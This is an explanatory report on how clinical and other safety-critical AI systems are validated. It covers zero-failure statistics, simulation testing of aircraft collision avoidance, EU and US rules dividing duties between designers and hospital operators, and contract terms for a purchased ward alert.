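*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026) reviews 46 frameworks for evaluating medical AI and finds that most are reporting guidelines. Only 11.4% met the review's standard for rigour, which required testing on data independent of the development set and attention to study design. About 16% covered measures such as predictive values or calibration. These criteria are somewhat harsh for reporting checklists, which are meant to make researchers disclose what they did. Still, a hospital will find few standards for deciding when a system is good enough to use.

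### Three hundred cases without a failure

Operators often point to a run of cases in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in n independent cases, the rule of three says with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 cases without a failure, an operator can rule out only failure rates above about 1%, so a hospital that made 20,000 such decisions a year could still have up to about 200 failures. To rule out rates above one in 1,000, it would need 3,000 cases without a failure, and for one in 100,000 it would need 300,000.

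One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. If the designer then corrects the fault, strictly the count has to start again, because the old cases tested a different system.

The cases must also be independent. If a hospital runs 30 cases ten times each and the model always answers a given case the same way, the 300 clean results count as only 30, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. Staff must be able to recognise failures, too. If they notice only 40% of them, finding none in 300 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of 2.5%.

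Good human review reduces the number of cases needed. Suppose the hospital wants fewer than one harmful error in 1,000 decisions. Without review, it needs 3,000 cases with no harmful errors. If reviewers catch 80% of the system's errors, the system itself may fail up to once in 200 cases, and 600 such cases are enough. However, the hospital has to count the system's errors before review, and it also needs evidence that reviewers catch 80% of them.

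### Simulating rare disasters

Some failures are too rare and too terrible to count in real use. Airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend if a collision is likely. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed a newer family, called ACAS X, for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Showing from flights alone that collisions happen less than once in ten million flight hours would take about 30 million hours without a collision.

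ACAS X chooses its advice much as the ward doctor's threshold rule does. Its designers gave a collision a very large penalty and a needless alert a small one. A computer then worked backwards from the moment when two aircraft would be closest, found the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and stored the answers in a table.

To test the system, researchers used radar recordings of real air traffic to build a statistical model of how aircraft meet, then generated huge numbers of simulated encounters from it. They could run each encounter with and without the system and count near-collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If a million simulated encounters produced 2,000 near-collisions without the system and 200 with it, the system would have cut the risk by 90%. The researchers could also look for encounters that would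 have been safe without the system.

Any error in the simulated world carries over into the result. Suppose the other aircraft turns suddenly in 1% of simulated encounters. Suppose also that, with the system in use, 1 in 100 of these encounters ends in a near-collision, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the rest. A million encounters would then produce about 200 near-collisions. If sudden turns occur in 5% of real encounters, the true figure is about 600. Running a billion simulated encounters instead of a million would make the operator's estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

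Simulated pilots can also behave differently from real ones. A standard assumption is that a pilot starts to respond to the system's advice within about five seconds, but real pilots sometimes don't follow it. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, the older system told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended because an air traffic controller had told them to, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. In the invented example, if a fifth of pilots ignored the advice and got no protection from it, near-collisions would rise from 200 to 560.

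Because no single test is enough, engineers combine several in a structured argument, often called a safety case. It starts with a claim, such as "this system makes aircraft collisions less likely", and divides it into smaller claims that each need their own evidence. Here, the smaller claims are that the simulated encounters resemble real ones, that the system does well in them, that the software follows its table of advice correctly, and that pilots respond as assumed. Researchers can check the first claim against new radar data, and mathematical proof can support some of the claims. In 2015, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University proved which advice was safe under stated assumptions about how the aircraft move. They also found situations where the version of ACAS X then in development gave advice that conflicted with their proof.

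A hospital could make a similar argument for an agent that prepares drug orders. It might claim that the agent rarely proposes an overdose, that separate software rejects any dose above a limit, and that a pharmacist checks the remaining orders. This argument is weak if one error can defeat several of these protections at once. If someone records a 70-kilogram patient's weight as 154 because the scales were set to pounds, the agent will propose more than twice the right dose, and a limit calculated from the same weight will let it through. The argument therefore needs effective challenge from someone who didn't write it.

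### Does every tool need a randomised trial?

Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether a system helps people, and there are good reasons to run more of them in medicine, where researchers have tested few authorised AI devices for clinical effectiveness. In December 2025, roughly 1,350 US devices lacked such evidence. But testing each one in a trial the size of the second one at Penda's clinics would take more than 13 million patients, and even that trial was too small to detect a modest benefit.

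Trials are also slow. The Swedish mammography trial published its main result nearly five years after the first women joined. Language models can change completely in that time, as they did in Metaculus's forecasting comparison, so a trial's results might apply to a system few people would still choose.

Waiting for more evidence can also do harm. Suppose a group of clinics makes 10,000 treatment decisions a year, 5% of them seriously wrong, and earlier tests suggest that an assistant would cut this to between 3% and 4%. Waiting two years for a trial would mean 200 to 400 more serious errors. If the tests were less informative and the rate with the assistant could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, adopting it immediately might prevent up to 400 errors over the two years or cause up to 600. In the first case the clinics could reasonably adopt the assistant and monitor the results, but in the second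 a trial is worth the wait.

Requiring a trial of every tool would therefore be too strict, but some tools should have one before wide use. The case for a trial is strongest when the system replaces a check that already works, when its errors can't be undone, or when nobody can predict how staff will respond to it. The case is weak when a tool only reorders a queue and a person still reads everything in it.

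Many operators could also randomise more easily than they think. For example, they could draw lots to set the order of a staggered roll-out, which takes almost no extra effort. Small operators can pool their results.

Operators can't run a new trial every month, so after each update they can repeat their own tests and treat the original trial as evidence for the whole arrangement (this kind of advice, shown to these staff at this point in their work). If the new version does at least as well as the old one, the trial's result probably still applies. Operators should also check that people use both versions in the same way. If doctors rejected one recommendation in five during the trial and now reject one in 50, the trial no longer describes how they make decisions, even if the new version is more accurate.

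## Who is responsible for validation, the operator or the designer?

No single organisation has everything needed for the tests described so far. The designer of a ward alert knows which records it used to train the software, how the software handles a missing blood result and what has gone wrong at other hospitals. The hospital knows its patients, how busy its nurses are, what it uses the alert for and what happened to each patient afterwards.

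Knowing about other customers matters most for rare faults. Suppose a fault affects one alert in 10,000. A ward with 100 alerts a month would see it about once every eight years. A designer with 200 such wards as customers would have about 24 cases a year to learn from. Even if the wards reported only one case in ten, the designer would hear of two or three a year.

The designer is much less able to predict how well the alert will work on a particular ward, because that depends on things it may never see, such as how quickly the laboratory returns results or whether a doctor is free at night. The table lists what each party contributes to the main tests.

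| Test | What the designer has | What the operator has |
|---|---|---|
| Review of design and training data | The data, the code and its own test results | Nothing essential |
| Back-test on local records | A list of any local records it used in training | The records and the outcomes |
| Silent trial | A way to run the system with its outputs hidden | Live data and a list of true cases |
| Choice of threshold | Control over the setting | A view of how harmful each error is |
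| Audit of how staff use the advice | Nothing essential | The staff, their workload and their cases |
| Test after an update | Knowledge of what changed | Stored cases to run through both versions |
| Search for rare faults | Reports from every customer | Reports from its own staff |

The design review can be done without the operator, and the staff audit without the designer. Every other test requires the two to cooperate, which either may have reasons to avoid. A designer may fear that a hospital will publish a bad result, and a hospital may not want to share patients' data.

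### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU AI Act assigns duties to both the designer and the operator of high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, courts and medicine. *Article 9* requires the designer to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights. The designer must also test the system before selling it, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance, such as a minimum sensitivity.

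Article 9 covers only risks that the designer can reduce through design or through the information it provides. If a hospital gives its nurses no time to answer alerts, the designer can't be expected to solve that. But the designer must consider how much training and experience users are likely to have.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the designer's instructions to state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could lower that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give results for particular groups of people and describe the data the system needs. An operator can use this information to check whether the designer's evidence applies to its own cases. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life but sets no minimum, so a system with a modest AUROC can comply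 if its designer discloses the score and can justify it.

The designer also has to make monitoring and human review possible. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, a copy of this part of the Act, requires systems to be able to record events automatically, partly so that operators can monitor them. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, disregard its outputs and stop it safely. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the designer to keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after the sale. That article mentions data which operators "may" provide, so a designer that wants regular outcome data from hospitals has to arrange it with them.

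The operator's main duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It has to:

- follow the designer's instructions;
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system on the basis of the instructions;
- keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

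If the operator has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, the operator must suspend it and inform the designer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, such as a death the system contributed to, the operator must tell the designer immediately, then the authorities and any importer or distributor. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal-governance rules in EU financial law.

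Article 26 does not explicitly require operators to test a system on their own cases before relying on it. A hospital could follow the instructions exactly, monitor everything they list, and still take months to discover that the threshold works poorly for its wards. The designer can close this gap by including a local silent trial in the instructions, which operators have to follow. Hospitals could ask for this when they buy a system.

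The Act also treats the two parties differently on automation bias. The designer must enable reviewers to remain aware of it, but awareness may not help much, as the experiment with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the focus on designers doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Only the operator can change a caseload that leaves reviewers 36 seconds per case. The duty to give reviewers "necessary support" could cover this, but the article that sets this duty doesn't mention time.

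### When the EU rules start to apply

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law. Stand-alone systems include some used in employment, education and law enforcement, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Much diagnostic software will get the later date because it counts as a medical device. The lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

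The postponement doesn't mention Article 72, which covers monitoring after sale, but it does cover the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The monitoring duty therefore seems unlikely to have much effect before those rules apply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

A designer that sold at least one copy of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A private clinic could therefore buy a system in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and neither the clinic nor the designer would have these duties, although medical-device law would still apply. For systems intended for public authorities, both the designer and the operator must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

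The amendment also lets the Commission relax some of the designer's duties for AI in products where other EU laws protect people equally well. This power doesn't cover the operator's duties in Article 26.

### When an operator becomes a designer

The European Commission's *Article 25* describes three ways an organisation can take on the designer's duties for a system somebody else built. It can put its own name on a high-risk system, modify one substantially, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An emergency department would do the third if it used a general-purpose chatbot to decide which patients doctors should see first.

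Whether a modification is substantial depends largely on whether the designer planned for it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a substantial modification as one that the designer did not foresee in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A hospital that moves the alert threshold within a range the designer has already assessed should remain an operator, but one that retrains the model on its own patients' data may well become a designer if the original assessment did not cover retraining. Hospitals need to know this before they modify a system, because local tuning is often the obvious response to a poor back-test.

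When an organisation becomes a designer, the original designer must give it technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access, including for testing and validation. An original designer that refuses can be fined. Ordinary operators have no equivalent right to technical access under Article 26, even though they could use it to test the system properly.

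However, the original designer owes no such help if it has clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. If a chatbot's terms rule out high-risk uses and an emergency department uses it for triage anyway, the hospital takes on all the designer's duties but has no right to the information it would need to fulfil them.

### US rules for hospitals

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so in health care the division of responsibility depends partly on whether software counts as a medical device. If it does, the designer may need to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must, among other things, let health professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on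 the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify for the exclusion.

The FDA read this exclusion narrowly in its 2022 guidance. Software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, generally counted as a device. In January 2026, the agency revised the guidance to say it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. The FDA treats software for time-critical decisions differently, because staff may have no time to examine its reasoning. The 2022 guidance listed a sepsis alert as an example of a device.

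The revision makes sense for a program that applies a well-established guideline, since adding poor alternatives to the screen wouldn't make anyone safer. But more software can now reach hospitals without FDA review. The exclusion also relies on the doctor to notice bad advice, and the experiments with planted errors suggest that doctors often don't.

Since January 2025, another federal rule has required designers of certified electronic-record systems to give users details about any predictive model they supply, including the data behind it, its intended use and how they tested it. The rule doesn't require the model to perform well, and it doesn't cover a separate company that sells its model directly to the hospital. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider cut in its certification rules. A hospital can protect itself against such changes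 by requiring the same details in its contracts.

For hospitals, the main national guidance is voluntary. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published it in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes health systems and technology companies. It recommends that hospitals set up formal oversight of AI, assess risks and bias, train staff, monitor systems in use and report safety problems confidentially. It also encourages them to ask a system's designers how they tested it and whether the test patients resembled the hospital's own. The guidance is sensible but leaves each hospital to decide how much testing is enough.

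### Proof before sale, local tests or independent laboratories

Many people think designers should prove a system safe before they sell it. Drug companies can't sell a new medicine and leave every hospital to find out whether it works. The designer profits from the system and is the only one that can correct it. Having hundreds of customers look for the same flaw also wastes time. If each of the 731 hospitals that used version 2 of Epic's sepsis model spent 300 hours on the same basic check, they would spend about 219,000 hours in total.

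The usual reply is that no test before sale can show how a system will perform everywhere. The four US health systems that tested version 2, for example, needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. Requiring extensive proof could also delay useful systems and favour large companies that can afford the trials.

This reply is convincing for thresholds and workloads, but a designer is still responsible for finding faults that would appear anywhere. Version 1 of Epic's model was of little use at Michigan when researchers counted only scores from before treatment began. A designer can run the same check on old records before selling a model. Version 1 had been available for about three years when Michigan's first critical study appeared.

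People who think operators should be mainly responsible for validation start from the same local differences. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that a model's success at other hospitals is a poor predictor of its success at a new one, so each hospital should test a model before using it and keep testing it afterward. Continued testing covers later changes in patients and software, which no earlier test could include.

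However, small operators often lack the staff and the cases to validate a system. Suppose a small hospital has 40 patients with sepsis in a year, and the system flags 24 of them in a silent trial. The estimated sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%, so after a year the hospital still wouldn't know whether the system met a 50% minimum. Within a month, though, it could find out whether data arrive correctly and roughly how many alerts staff would have to answer.

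Independent laboratories and shared registries could help with the shortage of cases. If 20 such hospitals pooled their results and the system caught 480 of 800 patients, the plausible range for its detection rate would narrow to between 57% and 63%. Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a national network of testing laboratories in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024). Nigam Shah of Stanford also co-wrote the paper by Youssef and colleagues, and the two proposals are reasonably compatible, since a laboratory can compare products while each hospital checks how its chosen product works locally. Registries can also collect reports of errors, as ECRI's reporting network does.

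However, a laboratory's patients may differ from a small hospital's as much as the designer's do, and a pooled result can hide one hospital where the system fails. The laboratory's certificate also applies to only one version of the system. It is also hard for a laboratory to be independent of whoever pays for the tests and supplies the data. When CHAI promoted a network of laboratories, some members of Congress objected that CHAI included large technology companies and health systems, which might end up judging their competitors' products. Public funding, published methods and a ban on testing one's own products would reduce that risk.

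Responsibility for validation is best divided according to who can detect each kind of fault. Designers should have to show that a system works at several hospitals unlike the ones where they trained it, since most buyers can't do that. Laboratories are most useful for checking those results and comparing rival products. Neither designers nor laboratories can find out whether the night staff on a particular ward answer their alerts, so even a small operator has to do some of the validation. Regulators could reasonably expect less statistical precision from a clinic than from a large hospital group.

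### The moral crumple zone

When a system fails, blame often falls on a person who had little to do with these decisions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

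One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised, and lost control. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them hides how automation had left them with little practice and then returned control to them at the most difficult moment.

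A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that legal responsibility can follow the same pattern. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The software detected her more than five seconds before the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its drivers and to guard against the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

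She bore some of the blame, and review would be worthless if reviewers could never be faulted for ignoring their job. Blame should depend on whether the person had a realistic chance to prevent the harm. In the earlier example of 10,000 recommendations, reviewers missed 120 of the system's 200 errors. The records would show a doctor's approval on each of those 120 wrong decisions, and someone reading them could easily conclude that the doctors had caused the problem.

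Planted errors offer a fairer standard because they show how often doctors catch mistakes. If doctors with the same caseload catch only 40% of similar errors, a doctor who misses one has done what most colleagues would have, so the operator should look at the workload, the screen and the system before it disciplines anyone. If colleagues catch 95%, the operator has more reason to ask what she did differently. An operator that has never measured the catch rate can't tell these situations apart, and has no good reason to treat a doctor's approval as proof that the decision was safe.

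### What the contract should settle

A contract can give operators rights that the law does not. The AI Act requires a written agreement between the designer of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, and the Commission's AI Office may publish model terms for it. The Act does not require such an agreement between the designer and the operator. A hospital therefore has to negotiate its own terms, ideally before it chooses a product, when it has the most bargaining power.

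**Access for testing.** The hospital needs permission to run the system on past records and silently on live ones. It also needs to export every score, because it can't tell from alerts alone which patients the system missed. It needs to settle whether it may publish the results, since some software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests without permission. Such terms are often called DeWitt clauses. US rules stop designers of certified health-record systems from silencing customers about safety problems, but those rules don't cover every AI supplier.

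The designer should give the hospital enough notice of an update to repeat its tests. With two weeks' notice, the hospital can test the new version on its stored records but can't finish a two-month silent trial. A contract could require 90 days' notice and let the hospital keep the old version during that time, with an exception for urgent security fixes. Designers can fairly object that supporting several versions costs money and that an old version may contain known faults. A hospital could accept shorter notice for updates that don't change the scores on its stored records.

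Koppel and Kreda reported in 2009 that contracts for electronic health records often protected the designer from liability even when its software contributed to an injury, on the reasoning that doctors should notice the errors. Many software contracts also limit the designer's liability to a year's fees. Under such a limit, if a hospital that pays $250,000 a year lost a $3 million lawsuit to a patient because of a fault in the software, it could recover only $250,000 from the designer and would have to pay the other $2.75 million itself. The designer would have little financial reason to prevent similar faults.

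A contract can divide costs between the two companies, but it doesn't settle what they owe to other people. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Designers can face claims too. The same year, a US federal judge allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers.

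A new EU product-liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective system will be able to claim compensation from its designer, and a contract can't remove that right. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as those from a wrongly refused loan. An injured person still has to show that the product was defective, although courts can make this easier in technically complex cases.

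A sensible principle for the rest is that whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply should pay for it. The designer would pay for harm caused by errors in its training data or by an update it failed to announce. The hospital would pay if it changed the units of a blood test without telling anyone, or left alerts unanswered because it had too few staff. The contract also needs to state which changes the hospital may make. Otherwise, the designer might refuse to pay, arguing that the hospital had moved the threshold.

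### Dividing the tasks for one purchased system

Suppose a 400-bed hospital buys the ward alert used as an example throughout this report. It wants to find patients who need a doctor within 12 hours. The hospital and the designer could agree on the following division:

| Stage | The designer | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | Provides results for each test hospital and patient group, and a list of known failures | Defines the use and requires at least 60% sensitivity with no more than five false alerts per true one |
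| Back-test | Identifies any of the hospital's records that it used in training | Runs the system on a year of records as they stood at the time |
| Silent trial | Supplies every score and corrects connection faults | Has doctors review a random sample of patients and chooses the threshold |
| Launch | Explains the system's limits to staff | Gives staff time to respond and measures how they use the alerts |
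| Routine use | Warns every customer about faults found at any of them | Monitors the results, reports errors and can suspend the alert at any hour |
| Updates | Gives 90 days' notice and keeps the old version available | Tests the new version and decides when to switch |

The hospital chooses the threshold because it bears the consequences of both missed patients and needless visits. The designer can advise, but may prefer a threshold that makes its product look good. If the hospital is too small to organise the silent trial alone, it could pay an outside laboratory or a larger neighbouring hospital to do the analysis, though its own doctors would still have to supply much of the information.

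In the eighth month, the hospital's nightly rerun of 200 stored records gives different scores for 11 of them. The designer hasn't announced an update. The medical director suspends the alert that morning, and nurses go back to calculating the old score by hand. The hospital sends the 11 records to the designer with the patients' names removed. All of them lack a recent blood result, and the designer discovers that a supplier has changed how the software fills in missing values. The designer restores the previous version and warns its other customers. The hospital reruns the 200 records, finds that every score matches the original, and turns the alert back on.

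Suppose a patient with no recent blood result got worse during the night, and the changed software gave him a score too low to set off an alert. The designer would bear most of the responsibility because it controlled the software and had promised to announce changes. The hospital would share it if nobody had looked at the rerun results for three weeks. The nurse on duty might have had 14 patients and no reason to think the alert had stopped working properly for one of them. Her name is the one in the patient's record, so the hospital should examine the software's version history, the rerun results and that night's staffing before it judges what she did.
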